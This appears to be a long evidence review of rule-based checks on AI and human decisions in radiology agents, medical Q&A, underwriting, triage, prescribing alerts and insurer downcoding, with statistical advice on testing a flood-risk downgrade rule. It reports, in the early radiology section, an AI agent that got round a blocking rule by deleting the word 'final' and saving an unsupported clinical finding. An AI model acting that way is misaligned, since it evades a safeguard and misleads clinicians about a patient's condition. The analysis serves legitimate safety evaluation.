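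The rules blocked 196 entries. Only 71 of these (36%) contained an error, so the other 125 blocks were unnecessary. One rule caused 63 of the 125. It rejects any claim about a status the designers had not written a check for, and it mostly caught agents reporting that they had finished their work. Without those 63 blocks, at most 53% of the rest would have been justified. That share is still not high, but the improvement shows how much a team can gain by logging which rule fired and repairing the worst one.

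The results also varied between agents, as the table shows.

| Agent | High-severity errors without rules | High-severity errors with rules | Entries blocked by rules | Share of blocks justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 35 | 11% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 16.7% | 15.6% | 13 | 62% |
| MiniMax M3 | 20.8% | 15.6% | 56 | 38% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21.9% | 21.9% | 15 | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.9% | 17.7% | 52 | 23% |
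| GLM-5.3 | 27.1% | 21.9% | 25 | 60% |

In theory, the same rules should be right less often when the model makes fewer mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fits this pattern because it had the fewest serious errors and the lowest share of justified blocks. But Qwen3.8-27B made three times as many errors and only 23% of its blocks were justified, so the kind of mistake an agent makes matters too. Gemma-4-31B had the highest share of justified blocks but no fewer serious errors than before. The differences for individual agents are too small to distinguish from chance.

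Across both conditions with rules, 170 runs had at least one justified block, and 41 of these (24%) still ended with a high-severity error. In one, the agent tried to record, as the finding of a final report, that a patient definitely had no blood clot in the lungs. It relied on a scan from another hospital two days earlier, although an automated alert on the current scan suggested a large clot. A rule blocked the entry because no final report existed, so the agent deleted the word "final" and saved the rest.

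This happened because the rule checked whether a medical claim had a source, not whether the claim was correct, so a misleading source satisfied it. In the misleading versions, 58% of the agents' wrong statements cited the misleading document. With both safeguards on, 17.4% of those versions still ended in a high-severity error. Using a stronger language model as the checker didn't help in a small additional test with two agents. Eminovic and colleagues conclude that the remaining errors come from false information that looks well supported.

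The unnecessary blocks did little measurable damage. The agents completed 60.1% of tasks correctly without the rules and 63.4% with them, a difference that could be chance. They could usually reword a blocked entry and continue. In one run with both safeguards, however, the safeguards wrongly blocked MiniMax M3's summary four times and the agent finished without saving it, which would have left a real department with no summary for that patient.

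All the cases were invented, and software scored the entries against the radiologists' answers. A language model from the same company as Claude Sonnet 5.5 helped draft the scenarios, which may have favored that agent. The error rates therefore shouldn't be taken as estimates for a hospital.

### Rules that withhold an answer

Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, tested a system that checks a model's answers to clinical questions and withholds any that the model can't repair. With each answer, the model fills in a form that states what kind of advice it is giving, how confident it is and what information is missing. Fifteen fixed rules in five stages then compare the answer, the form and the case. They catch, for instance, a form that software can't read, a specific drug dose in an answer that the form labels general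 education, or a lookup in the wrong patient's record.

When an answer breaks a rule, the system usually prompts the model to repair it, at most twice. If that fails, the user instead sees a fixed message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider". Wu and colleagues treat this as a referral to a clinician, although no clinician took over these cases in the experiment. They also ran the system without referral and scored the model's own answer instead of the message. The table shows the results for one of their two main sets of 200 scenarios, with repairs switched on.

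| Model | Violations without rules | Violations reaching users, with referral | Answers withheld | Violations without referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 3.0% | 78.5% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.0% | 11.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Wu and colleagues report that when referral was available, violations reached users in at most 6% of cases for every model and version of the system. In their main results, the highest figure is 4.0%. The models look almost equally safe by this measure, but a clinic using Qwen would have to handle 157 of the 200 cases itself, compared with one for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a separate test on 1,000 medical conversations written by physicians, no violations by Llama 3.1 8B reached users, but the rules had let through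 only 9.8% of its answers.

Without referral, the models' violation rates again differ widely. Qwen's rate is higher than with no rules, probably because the scoring counts answers as violations if the system would have withheld them.

A "violation" here is an answer that breaks the system's own rules. The system withholds such answers, so a low violation rate among the rest mostly confirms that the software works as designed. The rate doesn't measure how many of the answers were medically sound.

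An emergency physician reviewed 50 final outputs without knowing what the rules had decided. The outputs came from a larger test of Llama 3.1 70B on 2,935 scenarios based on patient records from three hospital sites, in which no violations reached users. Of 30 answers that the rules had allowed, the physician judged five potentially harmful, including two that were potentially catastrophic. The errors included a misread lab result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug, none of which the rules were designed to detect. With only 30 answers and one reviewer, the true share of potentially harmful answers could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%.

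In the other 20 outputs, a fixed message replaced the withheld answer. The physician saw only that message and judged that all 20 outputs lacked critical information. So we can't tell from the review how many of the withheld answers were good, which we would need to know to measure the harm from the rules' mistakes.

Some of the withheld answers were probably medically sound. In this set, 88 of Qwen's rule violations were unreadable or incomplete forms. Further training caused the same problem in Llama 3.1 8B. Without the rules, its violation rate rose by 13 to 38 percentage points across three tests, mainly because it no longer filled in the form properly. Wu and colleagues found that its clinical reasoning was intact, and 400 extra training examples of correct forms solved the problem. A hospital that updated its model in this way could suddenly face many more referrals even though its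 patients were no sicker and the advice was no worse.

### Underwriting prototypes

In insurance, an underwriter decides whether to accept a risk and on what terms. Singh and Bhowmick (2026), in *Governing the Edge*, built a prototype that prepares applications for business property and vehicle insurance. Six of its ten rules are hard stops, for example for a fleet of more than 20 vehicles. The other four are warnings that lower the system's confidence score, for example for an unrenovated building over 40 years old. A language model extracts the relevant figures from the application. Ordinary code then applies the hard stops, while a language model judges the warnings.

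Singh and Bhowmick compared the prototype with a single prompt to a language model and with a simpler sequence of agents that checks the rules only at the end. The table shows how many of 20 invented applications each one decided correctly.

| Type of application | Single prompt | Rules checked at the end | Prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple approval | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Warning | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
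| Hard stop | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Too uncertain to decide automatically | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| All | 15 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The prototype's advantage on hard stops comes from one application, for a courier firm with three vans. The firm's main driver had a record of drunk driving, reckless driving and an at-fault accident. The single prompt missed this and quoted a premium of $5,200. The prototype extracted three major violations, and the rule stops any application with two or more. Code applies that threshold reliably, but if the model had counted only one violation, the rule would have let the application through.

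The version with the rules at the end also caught all six hard stops, but it got every other application wrong, including the four simple approvals. Rejecting every applicant would give the same result, so a test of a hard stop has to include cases where the rule should not apply. Among those cases, the prototype did well on the simple approvals.

Singh and Bhowmick argue that building rules into the workflow catches more violations than checking at the end. Their results don't support this for hard stops, since both versions caught all six. The built-in rules do save work, because an application that fails never reaches the pricing step. Other advantages are still only planned, since the prototype's connections for flood maps, driving records and credit data return randomly generated values, and the hard stops don't use them. The estimate that the prototype replaces about 40 minutes of manual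 work comes from comparing its measured average of four and a half minutes with a published industry figure. No underwriter used the prototype in the test, and a single expert decided which answers were correct.

A larger insurance study used a critic instead of fixed rules. In *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, Roy and Singh (2026) had one language model draft a recommendation and another check it for errors. The first model could then revise the draft once before it went to an underwriter, who always made the final decision. On 500 selected cases, the accuracy of the recommendations rose from 92% to 96%.

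Most of the improvement that matters to an insurer came from wrongly recommending fewer risky applications for acceptance, down from 18 to five. A downgrade check could not have corrected any of these errors, because the first draft had underrated the risk. The critic also made about 3% of the final recommendations too cautious. About 12% of its objections were unfounded, but the first model could disregard objections and left its draft unchanged for 22% of them.

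The experiment did not test having the first model recheck its own work, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempt rather than the critic. Roy and Singh call their results an upper bound on what an insurer could expect in practice, because real applications are messier than the selected cases. They mention a fixed rule engine only as future work, so the insurance evidence on fixed rules in these two studies consists of 20 invented applications.

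### Rules first, model second

The rules can also run first, so that a model handles only the cases they can't. In *Who labels best?*, Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) used this approach to turn 2,923 radiology reports about suspected blood clots in the lungs into a table for research. The radiologists had written the reports with a template of 14 fields, each with a fixed set of permitted values, but they could edit the text afterwards. A simple program read each field and accepted it only if it exactly matched a permitted value and didn't contradict the other fields. If the text didn't match a permitted value, the program marked the field as a failure and passed it to a language model.

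The program failed on 769 of 40,922 fields (1.9%), and the failures were spread across 420 reports. On its own, it reached an F1 score of 0.81. When a language model handled the failures, the typical score was 0.99, compared with 0.95 for a language model that read every report. The combination also needed 85.6% fewer model calls, because the model read only the reports with failures.

In this arrangement, neither the rule nor the model overrules the other. The program can also detect a failure, because the text doesn't match any permitted value. A downgrade check has no such signal. When the lowering rule in the ultrasound study finds the phrase "no mass was seen", it has no way to detect that the next sentence describes a hematoma.

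The combined system's high score may overstate its accuracy, because Fink and colleagues took the program's accepted fields as correct and had two radiologists review only the failures. The combined system therefore couldn't lose points on the 98% of fields that the program had filled in, while a model working alone could. They checked 400 of the accepted fields against the work of other radiologists and found no mistakes by the program. That result is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.75%, or some 300 fields, which is more than the roughly 80 errors they measured in the combined system. The 400 fields also came only from reports without any failures, which were probably the easiest reports.

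The model's most common mistake in the combined system was choosing a value when the report was too unclear to support one. In 122 fields, even the radiologists could not settle on a permitted value after reading the full report. A team using this design would want the model to be able to refer such fields to a person.

Copying a finding from a finished report is also easier than judging a risk, because the right answer is normally in the text. A description of a flooded neighbourhood doesn't include its true damage level. Rules-first designs in which the rules make the risk decision itself need their own evidence from practice.

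### What a wrong rule costs

No study here ran the same rule in all three ways, but the measured share of justified blocks can be used to compare them. Suppose a rule fires 100 times and, as in the radiology study, the model was wrong in 36 of those cases and right in 64.

| Response | Result for the 64 cases that were right | How the mistake comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Change the label | 64 correct labels become wrong | Only if somebody checks the outcomes |
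| Block and ask the model to revise | 64 extra attempts, and some good entries lost | The model gets the reason and can respond |
| Refer to a person | 64 unnecessary reviews, and a delay for each case | The reviewer sees that the label was right |

Changing the label would correct at most 36 cases and make 64 correct ones wrong. The same rule can still be useful if it only blocks the label, because a needless retry takes little time. In the radiology study, an average run with Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 25 seconds without the rules and 27 with them, or roughly five extra seconds per block. Blocking also has a smaller benefit than changing the label, because a model may revise an entry without removing the error, as with the clot that the agent recorded as absent.

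Referral, known in decision theory as the reject option, takes more time per mistake but is more likely to find the right answer. If each review takes five minutes, 100 reviews take more than eight hours, or about 14 minutes for each error found. That may be reasonable for catching a missed cancer but is probably too long for a mislabeled garage. Waiting for review is also harmless for most insurance applications but dangerous for a patient with a stroke. In Wu and colleagues' system, if the rules withheld a good answer, the patient would have received only the advice to ask someone else.

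In the earlier formula, the rule's accuracy is the same in all three cases, but C, the loss from a wrong firing, differs. With 36 justified firings and 64 wrong ones, a response is worthwhile only if the loss from a wrong firing is less than 56% of the gain from a justified one. A few seconds of computing time is easily within that limit when the error would have been serious, but the harm from falsely downgrading an urgent patient almost never is.

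## Evidence from deployed rules in triage, prescribing and claims

Noora Health, a non-profit that supports families in India after a hospital stay, has used a language model with clinician-written rules on real patients' messages since June 2026. Its nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month over WhatsApp, mostly about pregnancy and newborns. Their most urgent task is to spot people who need immediate in-person care. Jagga and colleagues, who built the system, report a test of it and its first results in use.

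### From a message to an emergency flag

Families write in seven languages, usually in Roman letters, and often mix languages within a sentence. A language model translates each message into English and picks out symptoms from a list of 184 that the clinicians drew up. The clinicians also collected 745 ways patients describe these symptoms, such as "bachcha move nahi kar raha" for reduced movement of the baby. The model also picks out any context, such as the stage of pregnancy.

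Fixed rules then decide whether to flag the message as an emergency. Of the 231 original rules, 141 need only one symptom, such as a seizure. The other 90 also need a second symptom or a particular context. For example, abdominal pain alone doesn't trigger a flag, but abdominal pain with vaginal bleeding does. Nurses and doctors review the flags and make the final decision.

The table gives precision alongside the recall figures from the test on 427 messages, 147 of which were emergencies. The counts follow from precision and recall.

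| System | Recall | Precision | Emergencies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of danger signs (the old system) | 0.565 | 0.654 | 83 | 44 |
| Model with the rules in its prompt | 0.837 | 0.586 | 123 | 87 |
| Model extracts symptoms, rules decide | 0.810 | 0.620 | 119 | 73 |

Because of their content, the rules helped catch at least 36 more emergencies, whether or not the model applied them. Taking the decision away from the model then resulted in four fewer emergencies caught and 14 fewer false alarms, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance. It also made each message 1.5 times as expensive to process.

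Noora Health wanted a new system partly because the old one raised too many false alarms, but the new one raised more on this test. Some of the new system's apparent mistakes may be matters of opinion, since the two clinicians who independently labeled all 769 messages in the full dataset agreed on 83% of them. The senior clinician's label was used for the rest.

The clinicians can trace each of the system's mistakes to its source, which helps because different mistakes need different repairs. One woman wrote that she had completed nine months of pregnancy and that the date of her operation had passed. The system missed this emergency because the clinicians' list had no symptom for an overdue pregnancy. Another message asked what to do about swelling on an unborn baby's lungs, and the model extracted "breathing difficulty" as if the mother had it. The system then correctly applied its breathlessness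 rule to a false input, so changing the rule would have been the wrong repair.

Clinicians have added 48 rules since the launch without asking engineers to rerun the full evaluation. A new emergency rule that is too broad creates false alarms, which nurses will see. Narrowing an existing rule is riskier because it removes flags, as a downgrade does, and a mistake could leave a real emergency unflagged. Jagga and colleagues propose narrowing the rule that flagged a woman who was still bleeding a month after a caesarean.

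### What the nurses' corrections measure

Nurses can mark a flag as an over-escalation or report an emergency that the system missed. By the time of the paper, the system had sorted 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535 (18.7%). Nurses marked about 5,080 of the flags (17.8%) as over-escalations.

The 17.8% over-escalation rate implies that 82% of the flags were right, compared with 62% in the test. The everyday messages were probably easier. In the test, the rules flagged 26% of the messages that were not emergencies, which is more than the share of all messages they flagged in use. But nurses also have to take an extra step to mark a flag as wrong, so any false alarm they leave unmarked counts as correct. Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that nurses under time pressure make mistakes or depart from the protocol, and they plan to check the corrections. They report no over-escalation rate for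 the old system, so we can't tell from the 17.8% whether false alarms became less common.

Missed emergencies are harder to count. The nurses did not report more of them than before, but the paper gives no number for either period. Nurses answer the routine questions themselves, so one of them should eventually read any emergency message that the system failed to flag. That is an advantage over a flood map, where a low label may mean that nobody visits. But the nurse may reach the message late, fail to recognise the danger, or refer the patient without recording the system's mistake.

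If the nurses' marks are accurate, about 23,450 flags were correct. If the system also caught 81% of emergencies, as it did in the test, it missed roughly 5,500 others. The true number could be much lower, since emergencies in everyday messages may be easier to recognise too. Nurses made no extra reports, but both systems could still have missed many emergencies.

Rules in triage, prescribing and claims make the decision themselves, so their accuracy results carry over to downgrade checks less well than their method of collecting feedback does. Staff who handle every flagged case can keep a running count of over-severe labels, which an organisation can use to judge whether it needs a downgrade check. The same feedback is much less useful for finding false downgrades.

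### Missing information and less urgent labels

Written guidance also accounts for most of the gain in the telephone triage system that Janiszewski and colleagues tested. When the researchers pasted the selected nursing guideline into the prompt and let the model choose the level of care, its accuracy rose from 47% to 90%. Having the model answer the guideline's questions one by one, with a fixed rule determining the outcome, added five more points. A general web search raised the model's accuracy only to 50%.

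The model alone also made consistent errors. When scenarios were sorted into five broad bands of urgency, it chose the wrong band in all ten runs for 12 of the 50 scenarios. Most of its errors overstated the urgency, so a downgrade check could in principle target them. The guideline system chose the right band in all ten runs for 47 scenarios, and at least once for the other three.

The system did much worse on cases from other sources. Its accuracy was 41% on 43 short cases from one earlier study and 58% on 37 from another. More than half of the errors in the first set were failures to reach any answer, while most in the second were confident answers at the wrong level. Clinical experts thought many of the cases had too little detail to settle without questioning the patient. The system can't ask questions, and it treats any symptom missing from the note as absent. This assumption is harmless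 when a test case includes every relevant detail, as the guideline publisher's cases did, but a real intake note may be less complete.

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) introduces an evaluation framework called SAFE-Triage and uses it to compare two tools that advise patients before they reach a hospital. One tool uses a language model for every step. The other uses a statistical model to set the level of urgency from age, sex, medical history, the main complaint and a series of yes-or-no symptoms, and uses a language model only to phrase the questions and write up the result. The first four rows below come from 10,030 past emergency visits, and the last from 20 repeated runs on each of 40 cases.

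| Measure | Language model | Statistical model with structured questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same level as the triage nurse | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Less urgent than the nurse's level | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| More urgent than the nurse's level | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Most urgent patients placed at least two levels too low | 1.9% | 45.1% |
| Average share of runs giving a case's most common level | 85% | 100% |

The structured tool gave the same triage level every time and wrote shorter, more readable text, but it under-triaged more than twice as many patients as the language model. Its over-triage rate was only two percentage points lower. It under-triaged 58% of patients with complaints suggesting an acute neurological problem, compared with 26% for the language model. Clinicians rated its output lower on every dimension, although they knew which tool had produced it.

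Heerschap and colleagues fitted the statistical model to the same 10,030 visits, which gave it an advantage. Its accuracy was 39.6% on visits held back from the fitting. The nurses who set the reference levels could see the patients and measure their vital signs, which neither tool could do, so some disagreements may not be errors. Every patient in the sample was later admitted to hospital, and only 43 had one of the two least urgent levels. The comparison therefore can't show whether structured questions prevent over-triage among people with minor problems, who would gain most from a downgrade.

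It also can't isolate the effect of fixed rules, since the tools differed in several ways. One plausible cause of the under-triage is again the treatment of missing information. The statistical model counted a symptom as absent if the notes didn't mention it, and a yes-or-no question makes it hard for patients to say they are unsure. The flood check has a similar weakness when it lowers a label because a rationale contains no severe phrases. A safer downgrade rule would require a recorded reassuring fact, such as a measured water level below the floor, and leave the label unchanged when the measurement is missing.

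### Drug alerts and the doctors who override them

Hospitals have much longer experience with fixed rules that check human decisions. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, software compares the order with the patient's other drugs, allergies, age and kidney function. If a rule matches, the doctor sees an alert and can usually override it by giving a reason.

In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about drugs that may interact. They estimate that clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts, with rates in individual studies between 55.4% and 95.7%. The share of overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

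*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), an earlier review of 23 studies, covers more types of alert. It collects cases in which pharmacists, doctors or other reviewers checked the overrides against patients' charts and published guidelines. The table gives the lowest and highest figures among the individual studies listed in the review. The review's own summary gives somewhat different ranges for three of these types.

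| What the alert warns about | Alerts that clinicians overrode | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |

A high override rate therefore doesn't show by itself that a rule is bad. In one of these studies, by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers agreed with 92% of the allergy overrides but only 12% of the kidney ones. These figures imply that at least 71% of all allergy alerts were unnecessary, while clinicians wrongly dismissed about 69% of all kidney alerts. A hospital that looked only at the override rates would have weakened both rules, although the kidney rule was usually right.

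Many of the appropriate overrides rest on a fact the rule didn't use, commonly that the patient has already taken the same combination without trouble. The rule in the Canal Row example similarly didn't use the fast current, but in prescribing a doctor can supply the missing fact before the rule does any harm. Other reasons for overriding are less convincing. O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that "Will monitor", one of the most common, reveals little about why a clinician rejected the alert.

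The form of an alert also affects how often people comply. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports results from a specialist hospital that uses three strengths of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the 3,427 prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2% of 68,341, and reminders 1% of 52,146. The three strengths covered different problems, so strength alone doesn't explain the difference. Stopping a prescription also doesn't prove that the rule was right. Still, the figures show that a reminder may change almost nothing, and that when a mandatory rule is wrong, its mistake will nearly always affect the patient's treatment.

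There is little evidence about patients' health. Only five of the studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed clinical outcomes. Poly and colleagues found five studies that looked at harm from drugs, and report that it increased after inappropriate overrides in all five. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review that searched for trials and other comparative studies up to the end of 2024, describes the effect of interaction alerts on patients' outcomes as unproven.

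Two differences limit what designers of downgrade checks can learn from this history. The rules check decisions made by people, who make different mistakes from language models. Drug alerts also warn of danger, so a wrong one normally wastes only a few seconds of a doctor's time, and hospitals can tolerate many of them. A downgrade check that was wrong as often as some of these alerts could not be justified, because it lowers the risk label automatically and its mistakes remove a warning.

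### Insurers that lower billed visit levels

Health insurance is a closer match. US doctors bill many visits at a level based on the visit's complexity, and insurers pay more for higher levels. In downcoding, the insurer lowers the level and pays less.

In October 2025, the insurer Cigna began a program of this kind for visits billed at levels 4 and 5, the two highest. Cigna may reduce a code "to a single level lower" if the claim doesn't support the billed level, according to the policy wording quoted in an American Medical Association (2025) letter asking Cigna to withdraw it. The flood check has the same one-level limit.

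*Cigna's downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups* (Cantrell, 2025) reports that the policy relies on the main diagnosis and other data on the claim. The claim form doesn't contain the doctor's notes. In a letter to federal agencies, the family physicians' association AAFP (2025) argued that a family doctor may see a patient for a routine condition and spend most of the visit on several others. The association also wrote that it could not obtain any insurer's criteria for lowering a visit's billing level. Doctors who can't see the rule can't tell whether it misclassified a claim or applied a standard they didn't know about.

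According to the American College of Radiology notice *CMS NCD Updates and Coding Revisions*, Cigna pays promptly at the reduced level and notes the change on the payment statement. The doctor can then send in the records, and Cigna corrects the payment if they support the original level. The reverse order would be safest for a risk label, with the original label staying in place during a review.

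Cigna also applies the rule only to some doctors. Pierce (2025), in *Cigna Clarifies Terms, Conditions of Its High-Level E/M Downcoding Policy*, reports that the company reviews 12 months of claims to identify doctors who consistently bill higher levels than their peers. It expects the policy to leave more than 97% of providers unaffected. This selection should raise the ordinary error rate among the claims the rule examines, so by the precision formula more of its reductions should be justified. The same approach could work for a model that overrates only certain kinds of case. But frequent high ratings can be correct, as when a doctor treats unusually sick patients or a model labels cases from a district that floods badly.

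A doctor can ask to leave the program after appealing five reductions, if the reviews show correct billing at least 80% of the time. Five cases are too few to judge this reliably. If a doctor bills correctly 80% of the time and Cigna reviews five of the claims at random, at least four will be correct in only 74% of samples, and the doctor would stay in the program in the other 26%. In practice doctors will choose their strongest cases to appeal, which makes their billing look more accurate than it is.

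The 80% standard also shows how the balance of costs can shift when someone else pays for the mistakes. A doctor who wins three of five appeals remains in the program, although the rule was wrong in most of the cases reviewed. Under the cost formula, a rule that is right 40% of the time is worthwhile only if a wrong reduction costs less than two thirds of what a justified one saves. That seems doubtful for society as a whole, since a wrong reduction takes the same amount from the doctor and adds the work of an appeal. But the insurer loses nothing on a wrong reduction if nobody appeals.

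### Virginia's list of 790 diagnoses

An older program in Virginia based downgrades on the wrong kind of fact, the patient's final diagnosis. In April 2020 the state approved a rule for Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. The rule was meant to limit the cost of emergency room overuse, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Va. Hosp. & Healthcare Ass'n v. Roberts* (2023). ACEP Now's *VACEP legal victory illustrates why the prudent layperson standard still matters* explains that the rule reduced payment to that of a Level 1 visit if the final diagnosis was on a list of 790. Unlike Cigna's policy, it could lower payment by more than one level.

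Patients and triage nurses have to act on symptoms, before an examination leads to a final diagnosis. Someone with chest pain may turn out to have indigestion, but the visit was still a reasonable response to a possible heart attack. The prudent layperson standard in US law therefore judges an emergency visit by what a sensible person without medical training would have feared. Similarly, Heerschap and colleagues decided against judging triage mainly by whether patients later needed intensive care or died, because prompt treatment can save a patient who was correctly rated urgent.

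The same mistake is possible with other risk labels. Engineers might build a rule from streets that stayed dry, but some of those streets may have stayed dry because crews saw a high risk label and brought pumps. A rule that treats those streets as low risk would move similar streets down the list, and they would not get pumps.

Hospitals and doctors challenged the Virginia rule in court. VACEP's *Update on Virginia's damaging Medicaid budget item*, from the state's emergency physicians, put the loss at $40 million and the payment for a listed visit at $15.45. On 27 April 2023 a federal judge ruled against the program because the state had not followed federal law in adopting it, according to AAOS's *Downcoding Action Guide* (2026), a guide for orthopaedic surgeons. VACEP's *The latest on the Downcoding case* reports that the state then stopped lowering claims and agreed to repay those from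 the ruling date onwards. The doctors later lost a second case over the earlier claims, so nearly three years of reductions, starting in July 2020, remained in place.

The court decided whether the program was lawful, not how many of the 790 diagnoses belonged on the list. The physicians' estimate of their losses doesn't show that number either, because it would include both justified and wrong reductions.

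### Why successful appeals say little about the error rate

Appeals miss some wrong downgrades because many doctors never file one. Hardy (2026), in *Are payors downcoding your evaluation and management services?*, puts the loss at $15 to $75 per claim, often less than the administrative cost of an appeal. Some practices may not notice the reduction, because insurers don't always use the code that identifies a lowered level, and without it the reduction can look like an ordinary adjustment under the contract. Hardy recommends comparing every payment with the expected amount.

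The available figures on appeals cover denied claims, which the insurer refuses to pay, rather than lowered levels. Health Information Associates' *Are you appealing?* (2018) summarises a US government inspector's report on private Medicare plans between 2014 and 2016. Patients or providers appealed only 1% of denials, and the insurers reversed 75% of those. So at least 0.75% of all denials were wrong, but the true share could be almost anything above that, because nobody reviewed the other 99%.

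ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says* reports that independent reviewers overturned 46.7% of 51,394 denials in New York between 2019 and 2025. Those cases had reached the third level of appeal. The rate is evidence that many contested denials were wrong, but it would be a mistake to apply it to uncontested ones, let alone to visit levels.

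Some lawmakers have tried to make reductions easier to challenge. The AAOS guide describes a 2024 Tennessee law that requires dental insurers to state the reason for any lowered code. A New York bill would classify downcoding as an adverse decision, giving doctors the same protections they have when an insurer refuses to approve a treatment. Cigna paused its policy in California after the state's medical association questioned the policy's legality with regulators.

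These remedies work only if someone knows about the reduction and has a reason to contest it. Many doctors don't appeal even though they receive a payment statement and lose money. A resident of Canal Row would receive no statement if a rule moved the street from high to medium risk.

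## How to test a downgrade check before relying on it

The residents of Canal Row can't contest a downgrade that nobody tells them about, so the city has to look for false downgrades itself. It can do much of this before the check affects any inspections, by testing it on past cases whose true risk level is on record.

### Freeze the labels and log every change

The engineers run the model once on all the past cases and save each label and rationale. They then run the rule on the saved output, so any difference between the two sets of labels comes from the rule.

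If they ran the model twice instead, once with the rule and once without it, random variation in its answers would blur the comparison. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures this variation with a null test, which compares two runs of an unchanged model. It cites earlier research in which unchanged commercial models gave answers that differed from their previous ones at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. The flood check changed only 2.0% of GPT-4.1's labels, so variation at those rates could hide its effect.

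If part of the rule is in the prompt, as in R2RAG-Flood, a team that wants to test the rule's effect separately should remove that part from the prompt, apply the rule only to finished output, and deploy it the way it was tested.

One frozen set of answers shows only what the rule did to that set. A second run would produce different rationales, so the team should freeze several runs and test the rule on each. The test should use the same temperature as the live system. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because this changes the model's behavior.

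The log should record the old and new labels for every change, along with the true level, the clause that fired and the phrase or measurement that triggered it. Recording the clause matters because a bad clause can be missed when only totals are reported, such as the medium-to-low clause that caused DeepSeek-R1's net loss.

### Why accuracy is a poor test when severe cases are rare

Suppose 100 of 10,000 streets are truly high risk and the model labels 80 of them high. A rule corrects 100 labels that were too severe and wrongly lowers 40 of the 80 correct high labels. Accuracy rises by 0.6 percentage points, while recall for high-risk streets falls from 80% to 40%.

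Even if the rule had lowered all 80, those mistakes would have reduced accuracy by only 0.8 points. False downgrades from high can reduce accuracy by at most the share of all cases that are truly high and correctly labeled, so accuracy reveals less about severe cases when they are rarer. In the flood experiment, GPT-4.1's six false downgrades lowered accuracy by 0.13 points, and its 16 corrections raised it by 0.35. A test report should therefore give the number of severe cases that the rule lowered alongside the total number in the test.

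### Could the result be luck?

McNemar's test is the usual way to compare two sets of labels for the same cases. It ignores every case that was right both times or wrong both times and looks only at those that switched. For GPT-4.1, 22 labels switched, with 16 becoming right and six becoming wrong. If the check were equally likely to correct a label and to spoil one, each switch would be like a coin toss. The chance of six or fewer heads in 22 tosses is:

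(1 + 22 + 231 + 1,540 + 7,315 + 26,334 + 74,613) ÷ 2²² = 0.026

The terms in the bracket are the number of ways to get zero heads, one head, and so on up to six. Doubling the result to include equally lopsided splits in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

A medical example in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* by Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) happens to have the same split of 16 to 6. They show that the exact version of the test is too cautious, and recommend a version that counts only half the probability of the observed result, which gives a p-value of 0.035. An overcautious test can be unsafe because it also needs more cases to confirm that a rule does harm.

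The table applies the exact test to the DeepSeek-R1 counts as well, taking the published matrices at face value.

| Comparison | Better | Worse | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, labels that became right or wrong | 16 | 6 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1, labels that became right or wrong | 60 | 70 | 0.43 |
| High-to-medium clause only | 25 | 20 | 0.55 |
| Medium-to-low clause only | 35 | 50 | 0.13 |
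| Medium-to-low clause, all moves towards or away from the truth | 35 | 65 | 0.004 |

With 130 switches, the data for DeepSeek-R1 are consistent with anything from a net loss of about 33 correct labels to a net gain of about 13, so the p-value of 0.43 doesn't show that the check was harmless.

The last two rows describe the same clause. McNemar's test leaves out the 15 severely damaged cells that went from medium to low, because their labels were wrong both before and after the change. Counting them as harmful makes the evidence against the clause much stronger. A team should decide which changes count as harmful before it sees the results, or it may pick the definition that favors the rule. The test also gives every switch the same weight, although all six of GPT-4.1's spoiled labels were on severely damaged cells.

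### Neighbouring cells are not separate pieces of evidence

These p-values assume that the switches are independent. The flood cells are only 500 metres wide, and adjacent ones share rain, drainage and often the same neighbours in the prompt. If the rule is wrong about one cell, it may well be wrong in the same way about the cells beside it.

In an extreme case, GPT-4.1's 22 switches would come from 11 pairs of adjacent cells that always switched together. That would leave only 11 independent results, eight good and three bad, and raise the p-value from 0.05 to 0.23. The real overlap is unknown, but any overlap of this kind makes the evidence weaker than a p-value of 0.05 suggests.

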